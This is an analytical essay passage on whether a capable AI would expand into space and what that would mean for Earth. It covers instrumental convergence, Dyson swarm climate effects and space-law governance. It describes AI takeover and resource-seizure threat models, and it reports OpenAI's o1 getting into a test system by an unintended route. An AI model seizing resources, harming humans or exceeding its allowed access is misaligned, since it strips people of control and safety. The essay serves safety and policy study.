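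The energy estimate is sound. A 10-kilogram probe at 1 percent of light speed has 4.5 × 10^13 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. Ten kilograms is far lighter than any replicator designed in detail, but even a 500-tonne one at that speed would have only 2.3 × 10^18 joules, 0.4 percent of the energy humanity uses in a year. It remains unknown whether the machine would work when it arrived.

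Ivliev's test for whether backups are rational is less convincing. He compares their cost with pV, where p is the chance of a catastrophe at home and V is the value of what would be lost. But a backup is worth only the part of that loss it prevents. If a probe has one chance in a million of restoring anything, its benefit is a million times smaller than pV.

The two halves of the proposal also conflict, because the quieter the expansion, the less we should expect to see of it and the less we can infer from its apparent absence. Ivliev lists probes below our detection limits as one of four possibilities but prefers the explanation that nobody came, because it doesn't require civilisations to coordinate or hide. Small, dormant probes wouldn't require either. Armstrong and Sandberg had already pointed out that taking over a galaxy discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

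Ivliev says he adds no new mechanism and offers the idea of quiet expansion mainly as a guide to where to look. He recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits in the solar system. If thorough searches there found nothing, that would be evidence against quiet expansion of a kind that infrared surveys of distant stars cannot provide.

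## Whether an AI would expand into space, and what that would mean for Earth

Ivliev expects an AI that manages risk to send out a few backups but otherwise not expand into space. Many writers on AI safety instead expect a capable AI to take nearly all the energy and matter it can reach, whatever its makers built it to do. They think it would expand as a means to other ends, even if it weren't ambitious and didn't like exploring.

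*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) called a version of this claim the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals because these make success more likely for a wide range of final goals. The paper also presented the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on one island could still have a use for more computers.

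*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extended the argument to space with the example of a robot that wants only to win chess games. More computing power would help it win, and most of the resources for that are in space. It would also want to arrive early, to use the resources for longer and keep others from taking them.

### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

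1. More energy and matter would help to achieve most final goals.
2. A capable agent will recognise this.
3. Space holds nearly all the energy and matter.
4. The agent will therefore expand into space.

The third premise is the safest, because the Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much power as the Earth intercepts, and the Earth has only 0.2 percent of the mass of the planets. The second is hard to deny if the agent is a superintelligence. Most of the dispute is over the first premise and the step from "this would help" to "the agent will do it".

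Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. It divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a score for the final state of each. The agent maximises the total,

U = U₁ + U₂ + ... + Uₙ.

In the model, the agent's resources determine which actions it can take. Space travel is represented by preventing the agent from acting in a distant region until it has used the resources needed to get there. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, meaning that its score for that region, Uᵢ, is the same whatever happens there. If the region's resources would at least replace those used to extract them, and would allow a higher score elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts them.

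Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the argument obvious. The proofs are still useful because they show that the argument assumes an agent always carries out the highest-scoring plan and that more resources can still raise the score.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people also have other goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He separates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Evidence for the first claim is not enough to establish the third.

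An AI could expand into space even if Thorstad's third claim is false. For example, it could mine asteroids with its owners' approval and never threaten anyone. His objection is therefore stronger against predictions that expansion would destroy humanity than against the prediction that an AI would expand at all.

Two other philosophers have tested the thesis with decision theory. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, considers an agent whose desires are picked at random and concludes that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to choose to acquire resources. One critic replied that his models contain no action that resembles acquiring resources for later use. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals.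 The thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An AI that already controls self-copying industry, as in this scenario, would be close to that case, so Tarsney's doubts apply least to it.

### Goals that might not lead to the stars

Some goals, such as making 32 paperclips, can be fully achieved with modest resources. But *The Superintelligent Will* points out in a note that an AI with this goal could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. This happens only if the AI sees no downside to checking. Suppose it starts with a one in a thousand doubt that it succeeded, each check cuts the doubt tenfold, and it treats each check as a loss equal to a billionth of the value of success. It would stop after six checks. In theory, then, a small aversion to using resources is enough to prevent endless checking, provided that it covers everything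 the AI might do.

Goals can also be limited in place or time. An AI that cares only about running one hospital until next Friday gains nothing from a swarm that takes decades to build. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also starts from a goal that extends some way into the future. Limited goals remove the reason to expand, but a company that wants an AI to cure diseases or run a business for years would have to give it longer-term goals.

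Impatience would only weakly limit an AI's expansion to nearby stars. An agent that discounts the future cares less about resources that arrive later, but Bostrom notes that it also cares less about the resources a future launch would use. Discounting therefore counts against a probe only for the time between launch and arrival. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a 42-year flight to Proxima Centauri reduces the value of what the probe finds by a factor of about eight, and a star's output would easily make up for that. For the 3-million-year flight to Andromeda, a rate of just 0.01 percent a year reduces the value by a factor of about 10^130, which no galaxy's resources could offset. An impatient AI might therefore build a Dyson swarm and settle nearby stars but never leave the galaxy.

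Aversion to risk could deter an AI from expanding if that meant fighting people for control. If a peaceful arrangement with a small share of the Sun's power would give it 99 percent of what it wants, and a failed attempt to seize everything would leave it with nothing, the attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 99 percent. But the same caution could lead it to fight if it saw human control as the greater danger.

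Training might also produce systems that accept limits. Thorstad notes that language models understand moral questions well, and doubts that a superintelligence would pursue a badly worded instruction whatever the consequences. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and explained why. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drawn attention to a less reassuring test from 2024. The server that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found another way into the test system and restarted the server with a command that printed the answer. One conversation and one hacking exercise, both with models that are now long out of date, are weak evidence of whether a far more capable system would accept limits or take over a solar system.

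Limits learned in training can also fail in new surroundings. Thorstad describes a simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys but, in places with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He argues that broad training makes such failures less likely, and that no known example is close to severe enough to cause a catastrophe. However, an AI running factories on Mercury would face conditions that its training had not fully covered.

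Finally, designers could choose not to build open-ended agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe two ways to avoid the result of their model: build systems that don't maximise anything, or give a maximiser goals that include what people want for the places where they live. One proposed system of the first kind accepts any plan above a set standard, but they warn that it might meet the standard by building another agent that does maximise. Yudkowsky makes the same point about lazy AIs generally, and adds that companies would replace an AI that did too little with a more profitable one. Competition between developers could therefore undo one company's restraint.

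These limits mean that intelligence doesn't automatically lead to expansion. But most of them have to be built in deliberately, and they have to last, both in the AI and in any successors it designs.

### Five motives for expanding

Armstrong and Sandberg showed how a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, then listed five reasons why it might want to.

| Motive for a civilisation | Does it carry over to an AI? |
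|---|---|
| Some groups want to settle space | Yes, if there are many AIs with different goals, or if people direct them |
| Some groups want to escape a dominant one | Yes, for an AI that expects others to shut it down or change its goals |
| Rulers want to prevent settlement or escape | Yes, for an AI or government that wants lasting control |
| Spreading out insures against disaster | Yes, for almost any AI with long-term goals |
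| Taking the universe first stops rivals from doing so | Yes, if the AI expects rivals that could threaten its goals |

As examples of groups with the first motive, Armstrong and Sandberg mention religious groups, space enthusiasts, and utilitarians who want to fill the universe with value. As a civilisation grows richer, such groups come closer to being able to pay for expansion themselves. Escape is attractive because space itself is expanding, so a group that leaves fast enough can reach regions where no later pursuer will catch it.

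Rulers might get there first and fill the universe with "police probes" that only stop others from building, even if the rulers have no other use for it. Civilisations might also expand to pre-empt rivals. Each might prefer an empty universe, but none can be sure that the others will leave it empty, so each has a reason to move first.

Of the motives for expansion, insurance against disaster applies most directly to an AI, since it follows from the self-protection that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Omohundro expects AI systems to spread copies of themselves across different locations. But a few hundred dormant backups would protect against most disasters, so insurance justifies much less expansion than the other motives do. Pre-emption, by contrast, gives an AI a reason to occupy everything within reach.

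The argument that some civilisation would expand depends heavily on variety, since only one group needs to be willing. A single AI with complete control would remove that variety, and could prevent expansion by deciding against it. Bostrom gives reasons why such a ruler might hold back from a technology, including the danger that the technology could threaten the ruler's stability. Self-copying probes light-years from home are a plausible example, since they might become rivals. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan reduces that danger by leaving little opportunity for the probes' goals to drift. It sends probes straight to their targets, so that as few as two steps of settlement separate the most distant colony from home.

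People could direct the expansion themselves. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay, predicts that humanity will eventually dismantle the Sun even if people stay in charge. One commenter on the essay disagrees. He or she expects most people to want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies, and thinks any reasonably democratic system would respect that. This is a good reason to expect Earth to keep its sunlight under such a government, but that government could still build a partial Dyson swarm.

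### Would an expanding AI leave Earth its sunlight?

An AI could harm people intentionally or as a side effect. It might harm them intentionally if it sees them as a threat, because they could switch it off or build a competitor. The AI in AI 2027's worse ending kills humanity in this way before it launches any probes. An AI that has nothing against people could still harm them by using something they need. A note in *The Superintelligent Will* covers both cases: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

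Some people who want faster AI development argue that Earth would be safe because the solar system is so large. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is

(Earth's radius / (2 × distance to the Sun))² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10.

Letting sunlight reach Earth for a year would deprive the owner of a complete Dyson swarm of as much energy as the Sun emits in 14 thousandths of a second.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that an AI that places no value on people would have no reason to leave them even the tiny share of the Sun's energy that reaches Earth. He compared it to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. The same share of that is $77, which Arnault could easily afford but won't send to someone just because they ask. Abundant resources elsewhere don't protect Earth by themselves. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion in their model, in which the AI leaves Earth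 alone only if taking its resources would use up more than it gained.

Light reaches Earth from every part of the Sun's disc, so a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 860,000 kilometres across to leave Earth in full sunlight, and the gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit. About 1.4 × 10^-5 of the Sun's output would pass through, 30,000 times what Earth receives. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be $2.3 million. Collectors farther out could recover most of the light that missed Earth. Maintaining the gap would be manageable, since a collector orbiting in Earth's plane would have to turn edge-on for about six and a half hours every 116 days.

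Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and taking it apart would require about a week of the Sun's total energy output. An AI that needed rock and metal on that scale would give up a lot of material by leaving Earth intact, but one that needed only thin solar collectors could get enough from a small part of Mercury.

Earth's living matter would be most valuable to an AI early on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite an estimate that plants and other living matter hold about 10^8 joules per square metre of land. That is roughly 1.5 × 10^22 joules across all of Earth's land, or 25 years of present human energy use. A Dyson swarm that captured a millionth of the Sun's light would collect the same amount of energy in 40 seconds. The danger from a resource-seeking AI is therefore probably greatest while it still depends on Earth.

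### Slight concern, trade and the chance of being judged

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that a superintelligence might care about people at least a little. Because sparing Earth is so cheap, a little could be enough. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, let Δu be the most that the agent's score can vary with what happens on Earth. Their theorem guarantees that the agent takes Earth's resources only if

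gain elsewhere > Δu.

If an AI values all the Sun's power at 1, and value rises in proportion to energy, it gains 4.5 × 10^-10 by taking Earth's sunlight. With the wider gap, the gain is still only about 1.4 × 10^-5. An AI that gave people's survival a thousandth of its concern would let Earth keep its sunlight.

An AI's slight concern for humans would also have to be of the right kind to protect them. In a simple example from Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent that cares about a region rearranges it to suit its own values instead of leaving it alone. An AI might similarly care about something that only resembles human welfare and remake people to fit. Likewise, Arnault has given many millions to charity, but to causes he chose. Those who expect some kindness reply that humans are not an arbitrary cause, since they already exist and made the AI. Nobody knows how likely training is to produce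 slight concern of the right kind, and this seems the most important open question about whether Earth would keep its sunlight.

Trade is a weaker protection. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that the law doesn't imply that trade always yields more than taking the other side's land. People would have to offer the AI something that it values more than the sunlight they use and that it couldn't get elsewhere with fewer resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that a powerful agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would.

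Defenders of trade reply that force has drawbacks too. People would resist, and other AIs might stop trusting one that killed its partners. Since an AI has little to gain from attacking, even small drawbacks could outweigh the benefit. This argument is persuasive for a world with several AIs of similar strength and laws that bind them, but much less so if one AI could kill everyone without a fight and run its industry without human help.

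An AI might also wonder whether someone is watching. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence may assign a significant probability to living in a computer simulation that another superintelligence runs. If so, the simulation might be a test of how it treats its creators. Or the AI might expect to meet alien AIs one day and want a record that makes it look trustworthy. Let p be the chance that a judge would reward it for sparing Earth, q the chance that a judge would reward it for doing the opposite, and L the share of everything it values that is at stake. Sparing the sunlight pays if

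(p − q) × L > 4.5 × 10^-10.

If the AI could lose everything, it has reason to spare Earth as long as the chance of being punished for destroying it exceeds the chance of being punished for sparing it by more than one in 2.2 billion. But the argument is unreliable, because an equally tiny chance of a judge who prizes efficiency would reverse it. Alien AIs also might not punish an AI for how it treated a much weaker species.

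### What a partial swarm would do to Earth's climate

A Dyson swarm could damage Earth even if its owners, human or AI, meant no harm. The effect depends mostly on whether the collectors are inside or outside Earth's orbit.

Solar collectors orbiting closer to the Sun than Earth does would shade Earth. If they were spread evenly over the sky around the Sun and covered 1 percent of it, Earth would lose about 1 percent of its direct sunlight. If the same collectors were confined to a narrow band near the plane of Earth's orbit that spans a tenth of that sky, they would block 10 percent. *Climate and Energy Assessment of SPS and Alternatives*, a report on solar power satellites, gives an old rule of thumb that 1 percent more heat at the surface warms it by 1 to 4 degrees Celsius. A 1 percent loss should cool it by a similar amount.

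The collectors' waste heat would offset some of the lost sunlight. If the collectors radiated everything they absorbed evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about the same total energy as before, but more of it would be infrared. The planet reflects about 30 percent of sunlight but very little infrared, so it could even warm slightly. Any power the owners sent elsewhere, for example in probes, would be lost to the Earth.

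A complete sphere inside the Earth's orbit would leave the planet in permanent darkness. Even if infrared from the sphere kept the Earth warm, plants couldn't live on it. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports Peters's finding that small spheres would either run too hot for their own solar cells or block too much of the Earth's sunlight.

Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would cast no shade but would add heat, because their inner faces radiate back towards the Sun and the Earth. Universe Today gives Peters's figure for a complete sphere: 140 degrees of warming. A rough calculation gives a similar result. The Earth now absorbs an average of about 240 watts per square metre of its surface. A complete black sphere at R times the Earth's distance from the Sun would add 1,361/R² watts from all directions. The Earth's effective temperature,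 the temperature at which it sheds heat to space, would become

T = ((240 + 1,361/R²) / σ)^(1/4).

| Radius of a complete sphere, in Earth–Sun distances | Added heat per square metre | Rise from today's 255 K |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,125 watts | 139 degrees |
| 2.13 | 300 watts | 57 degrees |
| 5.2 (Jupiter) | 50 watts | 12 degrees |
| 10 | 14 watts | 3.5 degrees |

Peters's figure of 140 degrees is therefore consistent with a sphere just outside the Earth's orbit. pv magazine summarises him as finding that a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit wouldn't endanger life. By this calculation, that could be true only if the sphere were very distant or partial.

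If the panels in Peters's 22 percent swarm, at 2.13 times the Earth–Sun distance, radiated equally from both faces, they would add about 27 watts per square metre and warm the Earth by about 7 degrees. To keep the warming below the 3 degrees he reports, they could send no more than about a fifth of their heat inwards. Their black outer coating helps because black surfaces radiate heat well.

Even an estimate of 3 degrees may be too low. Peters told pv magazine that conservation of energy is enough to answer all the relevant questions, which suggests that his estimate leaves out climate feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. In the simple calculation above, about 5 percent more heat produces 3 degrees of warming. By the old rule of thumb, the same increase in heat would warm the surface by 5 to 20 degrees, though the rule is crude and works best for smaller changes.

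Peters concludes that the builders would need a way to control the planet's temperature. A sunshade between the Earth and the Sun could cancel the extra heat by blocking about 5 percent of the sunlight. It would need an area of roughly ten million square kilometres, less than a ten-billionth of the swarm's area.

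## Whether the scenario matters for decisions about AI now

Nobody has to design that sunshade yet, and perhaps the rest of the scenario requires no action now either. Arguments about whether it does often treat three separate questions as one.

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is it possible? | Physics and engineering |
| Is it soon? | How fast AI improves and how fast factories can copy themselves |
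| Does it change what to do now? | Whether anything people can do today would alter the outcome, and at what cost |

Whether a swarm matters for decisions about AI now depends on more than how soon it could be built. Even if a swarm were only 20 years away, it might call for nothing beyond the work people already do to keep AI under control. A swarm a century away could still matter for a space treaty that governments sign in the next few years, if the treaty lasts that long.

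Preparing now is worthwhile if

p × d × V > c,

where p is the chance that the situation arises, V is what is at stake, d is the share of those stakes that the preparation would save, and c is its cost. Enthusiasts usually stress V and sceptics usually stress p. But if d is zero, neither matters.

### What official reports and laws cover

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does not list space industry among the risks of AI. It covers malicious uses (such as fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons), unreliable systems, loss of human control, and effects on jobs and personal autonomy.

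California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation.

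All three documents cover loss of control, so they address the start of AI 2027's worse ending, but not the probes. None of them covers a company or country using obedient AI to take most of the solar system's resources, because that could happen without an accident or a crime.

### AI could take over before it left Earth

An AI that could run mines and factories on Mercury could presumably also design weapons, break into computer systems and run factories on Earth. If it were hostile, people would lose control before the first solar collector reached orbit. Dyson spheres therefore add little to the case for preventing an AI takeover. The same tests, monitoring and alignment research would be worthwhile even if space were permanently out of reach.

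This is a good argument about hostile AI, but it leaves out what happens if nobody takes over. Stone, who rebuilt the Mercury model, lists the cases in which rules for space would hardly matter: everyone dies, an AI takes charge, everyone follows the advice of a benevolent superintelligence, or a small group seizes the world and ignores everyone else. Otherwise, several governments or companies would have powerful AI that obeyed them, and they could keep competing beyond Earth.

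### Uncertainty at every step

The scenario depends on six claims, from automated AI research to a motive for expanding. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of

0.7^6 ≈ 12 percent.

At 50 percent each, it would be under 2 percent.

This method can make almost any event look unlikely if the list of steps is long enough. People also tend to forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. Factories on the Moon seem unlikely today, but they would be much more likely in a world where robots had already built most factories on Earth. Some decisions depend on only some of the steps. A country could dominate the others with a millionth of the Sun's power, about 20 million times what humanity uses now, without completing a swarm or launching a probe.

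Uncertainty about how industry in space will develop makes it hard to choose good rules for it now. Someone who can't predict who will own lunar factories in 2045 will also struggle to say which mining rule would lead to a good outcome. A rule that looks fair now might protect whichever company happens to get there first. This uncertainty is a stronger reason to avoid detailed plans for space than to avoid keeping options open.

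### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the pace of change in people and institutions will also limit how fast AI is adopted, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They oppose policies built around superintelligence and prefer measures that make society resilient however AI develops.

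Industry on an asteroid could adopt new methods faster because it would have no old factories to redesign or workers to retrain. But its first machines would have to come from Earth, where companies need investors, launch sites and licences. SpaceX's licence for orbital data centres sets deadlines that run until 2040, even though those satellites don't copy themselves. Cotra's forecast avoids this delay only by assuming that AI systems will soon build and run their own supply chains, which is the point in dispute.

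Slow adoption would make the scenario distant, but some present decisions would still be relevant. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly 60 years with little change, and a successor adopted now that lasted as long would still be in force in the 2080s.

### Becker on distraction and power

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science journalist, rejects the scenario and the wider vision of the future it belongs to. *More Everything Forever* (Becker, 2025) examines technology billionaires' hopes for superintelligence, immortality and space empires. According to the publisher's summary, these obsessions are "about oligarchic power, not preparing for the future".

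In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, Becker said tech billionaires have adopted an ideology in which making themselves richer also saves humanity, and which excuses them from legal and ethical limits. Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025) reports his view that they know little about engineering or astrophysics and have little besides money to support their arguments.

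Both points are good reasons to distrust a billionaire's timetable, but they have less bearing on the physics, which comes mostly from people like Dyson, Freitas and Wright, who were not selling rockets. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of the book, compares hopes for AI to Renaissance alchemy, on which the emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money. The comparison works well for patrons who pay for promises, but less well for a Dyson swarm, because known physics allows a swarm, whereas chemistry could never have turned lead into gold.

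Becker also argues that growth has to end. If energy use kept growing by 3 percent a year, he told Hendrix, humanity would use all the energy available on Earth in a couple of hundred years and the Sun's whole output about 1,000 years later. Calculating from the doubling time gives similar results. This limit still leaves room for a complete Dyson sphere before growth stops.

Becker's most practical argument is about where attention should go. In his book, he calls climate change, inequality and the danger of nuclear war "social problems requiring social solutions". He thinks a superintelligence could solve global warming only by taking over the world, because the main thing missing is political agreement. Singularity Weblog's *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech's Future Myths* quotes a stronger version of the argument, that AI overlords and Mars colonies are "distractions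 from the present".

This is a strong argument against spending public money on space colonies or excusing present harms for the sake of a future paradise, but a weaker one against having a few lawyers work on asteroid rights, which costs very little. If Becker is right that these visions are about power, that is a reason to pay attention to who would own the machines. Some people who take the scenario seriously worry about this.

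### Taking over without a war

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make the main argument for paying attention now in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They point out that countries with a temporary lead in technology have often used it to seize land, which gave them a lasting advantage. Russia's territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and they attribute much of the country's power today to that land.

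The same could happen in space, with less violence. A country or company could take over the Moon and the asteroids without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer, but after enough doublings its industry would dwarf its rivals'. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that defending a star system may be much easier than attacking one. If so, whoever settled a star first could keep it, and the first division of the stars might last indefinitely.

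Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suspects that growth on Earth could settle the matter first. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out his reasoning. Once an economy can make its own workers, its growth may speed up as it gets larger. In Davidson's simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If its output starts at Y₀, then after time t it is

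Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where k is a constant. Suppose that one country starts with 60 percent of world output, the rest of the world starts with 40 percent, and the two don't trade or share technology.

| Growth of the larger economy so far | Its share of world output |
|---|---|
| None | 60 percent |
| 10-fold | 86 percent |
| 100-fold | 98 percent |
| 1,000-fold | 99.8 percent |

The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period. But a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, which is possible within Earth's physical limits. If the extra energy came from fusion instead of sunlight, its waste heat would warm the planet by about a degree, not counting climate feedbacks.

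Davidson notes that the model could fail if the rest of the world trades and so acts as one large economy, because a country would then need more than half of world output to pull ahead. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The model could also fail because no country can make everything it needs, but a leader might accept a few months of slower growth in return for lasting dominance.

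Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries can copy the leader. A country that leads in AI will want to sell its services abroad, and if its AI systems show German factories how to build robots, the robots will be in Germany. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by an alliance against authoritarian rivals or by a small group that had seized power. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, since spies would have no human employees to recruit. On that view, even a small country with a long enough lead could outgrow all the others, unless they attacked it or cut off its trade.

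### Stone's three stages

Stone divides the contest for long-term control into three stages:

1. Somebody gains control of Earth, through superintelligence or self-replicating machines.
2. If nobody does, somebody may gain control of the Sun's energy through a Dyson swarm.
3. If nobody does that either, the competition moves to other stars.

He guesses that the first stage determines about 70 percent of the long-term future, the second about 30 percent, and the third almost nothing. Someone with a swarm could launch faster probes than anyone else and block rivals' launches, so a race for the stars would probably be decided within the solar system.

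In response to Davidson's objection, Stone agreed that the two arguments rest on similar economics and said he was open to the idea that the second stage doesn't matter very much. Davidson's own essay instead argues that space could make one country's lead permanent. A country with 90 percent of world output would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and others would catch up unless it had claimed 90 percent of the solar system in the meantime.

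Davidson leaves open whether a country with, say, 60 percent of world output could take nearly everything in space. Much of the answer depends on the doubling time. Suppose two owners start with identical factories, the second starts a time h later, and both swarms double every T until together they catch all the sunlight. The first owner's swarm is then 2^(h/T) times as large as the second's.

| Doubling time | First owner's share with a 3-month head start | 1 year | 5 years |
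|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 51 percent | 53 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 year | 54 percent | 67 percent | 97 percent |
| 1 month | 89 percent | 99.98 percent | practically all |

If industry in space grew slowly, there would therefore be room for several owners, but if it grew very fast, whoever started first would get nearly everything. A latecomer could catch up by sending more machines in its first shipment. If the machines doubled in number every year, a latecomer starting five years behind would need to send 32 times as many as the first owner did.

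Competitors would presumably notice if someone started building self-copying factories. One critic told Stone that everyone able to build them would already be racing to expand on Earth, so nobody would wait a year to start. Stone thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that a builder could pass off the early work as asteroid mining, though not for long. Another critic replied that developing the missing technology would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could hide.

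### Blocking the way up

A leader might also try to stop rivals from launching by filling Earth's orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that a rocket leaving for deep space now has about a one in two million chance of being destroyed by debris, because it crosses the crowded zone in about eight minutes. Even if an accidental cascade of collisions made the trip 500,000 times more dangerous, a rocket would hit 0.25 fatal fragments on average, and 78 percent of rockets (e^(−0.25)) would get through.

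Deliberate blocking could be more effective. By the essay's worst-case formula, each kilogram of millimetre-wide grains in orbit would cause about 1.7 × 10^-7 fatal hits per launch. Ten thousand tonnes, roughly two-thirds of the mass of everything now in orbit, would cause an average of 1.7 hits per launch, and only 18 percent of rockets would survive. But the formula treats every hit as fatal, and shields can stop grains of that size. Small grains also fall out of orbit fairly soon, so an attacker would have to keep replacing them. The attacker would also need a self-sufficient industry in space beforehand, or it would be trapped on Earth too. And nobody could launch thousands of tonnes of grit in secret, so a ban would be relatively easy to enforce.

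### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basis of space law. Its first article requires countries to explore and use space for the benefit of all (quoted in E-International Relations' *The State of and Prospects for Space Governance*). Its second forbids them to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. *Mapping and Shaping the Lunar Legal Landscape* (Johnson, 2024) describes the resulting law as modest, with some explicit duties and prohibitions and broad freedoms.

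| Question | Answer under the treaty |
|---|---|
| Can a country claim an asteroid as its territory? | No |
| Can it own a factory that it builds there? | Yes |
| Can a company own the ore it digs up? | Countries disagree |
| Can one owner fill the best orbits around the Sun? | No limit, but countries must show "due regard" for others' interests |
| Who answers for private companies? | The country responsible for them, which must authorise and supervise their work |
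| Can a country withdraw? | Yes, after a year's notice |

The most important legal gap is who owns extracted ore. A 2015 US law lets American companies own what they extract, and the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for exploring the Moon, state that extraction isn't in itself appropriation. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought back asteroid samples with little objection. The 1979 Moon Agreement is stricter, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

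If taking a gram of an asteroid is legal, the treaty sets no limit on taking more. A company could use up a whole asteroid without claiming it. Sunlight has even less protection. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already runs on solar power in orbit around the Sun, and no rule limits how many collectors may orbit there. An owner could also shade a rival's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. The rival could complain that this broke the duty of due regard, but no court has automatic jurisdiction over such a dispute.

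Enforcement may be the larger problem. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* that the Cold War-era institutions for governing space are no longer effective. The treaty also works only through governments, so it might restrain a company that needs a launch licence, but would not stop an AI that had escaped human control.

### What people could do now

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions about space cannot wait until people have built a safe superintelligence and can ask it what to do, because some opportunities will close before then. Waiting is a common proposal, and they accept it for many other problems. But governments take years to negotiate treaties, and early decisions about asteroid mining could set precedents for much larger claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, so some of these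 precedents may be set soon.

Countries may also find it easier to agree to share resources before they know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of all resources to a 20 percent chance of everything. This follows if extra resources matter less the more a country has. For example, if the value of resources grew with the square root of the amount, a guaranteed fifth would be worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45 of the value of having everything, compared with 0.2 for the gamble. But the winner would have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this difficulty and hope that AI could help countries make binding commitments.

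They and others have proposed several rules:

- **Make large grabs clearly illegal.** *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* suggests promoting an interpretation of the existing treaty under which nobody can gain ownership of space resources just by seizing them. If that fails, countries would need another system for dividing them up.
- **Set a trigger.** MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits that apply only once AI progress has accelerated sharply or the space economy has reached 1 percent of the Earth's.
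- **Delay departures.** Missions beyond the solar system would need wide international consent.
- **Give new rules an end date.** Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later and took effect after another four. The temporary start helped to persuade other countries to join.

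A trigger keeps c low, because ordinary satellites and small mines could carry on as before. Drafters would have to define it carefully, since broad counts that include satellite television and navigation already put the space economy at around half a percent of world output. A rule on all departures would stop harmless craft such as the planned Fermi Explorer, so it would make more sense to restrict only machines that can copy themselves. An end date also carries a risk, because the rule might expire just as one country became strong enough to refuse to renew it.

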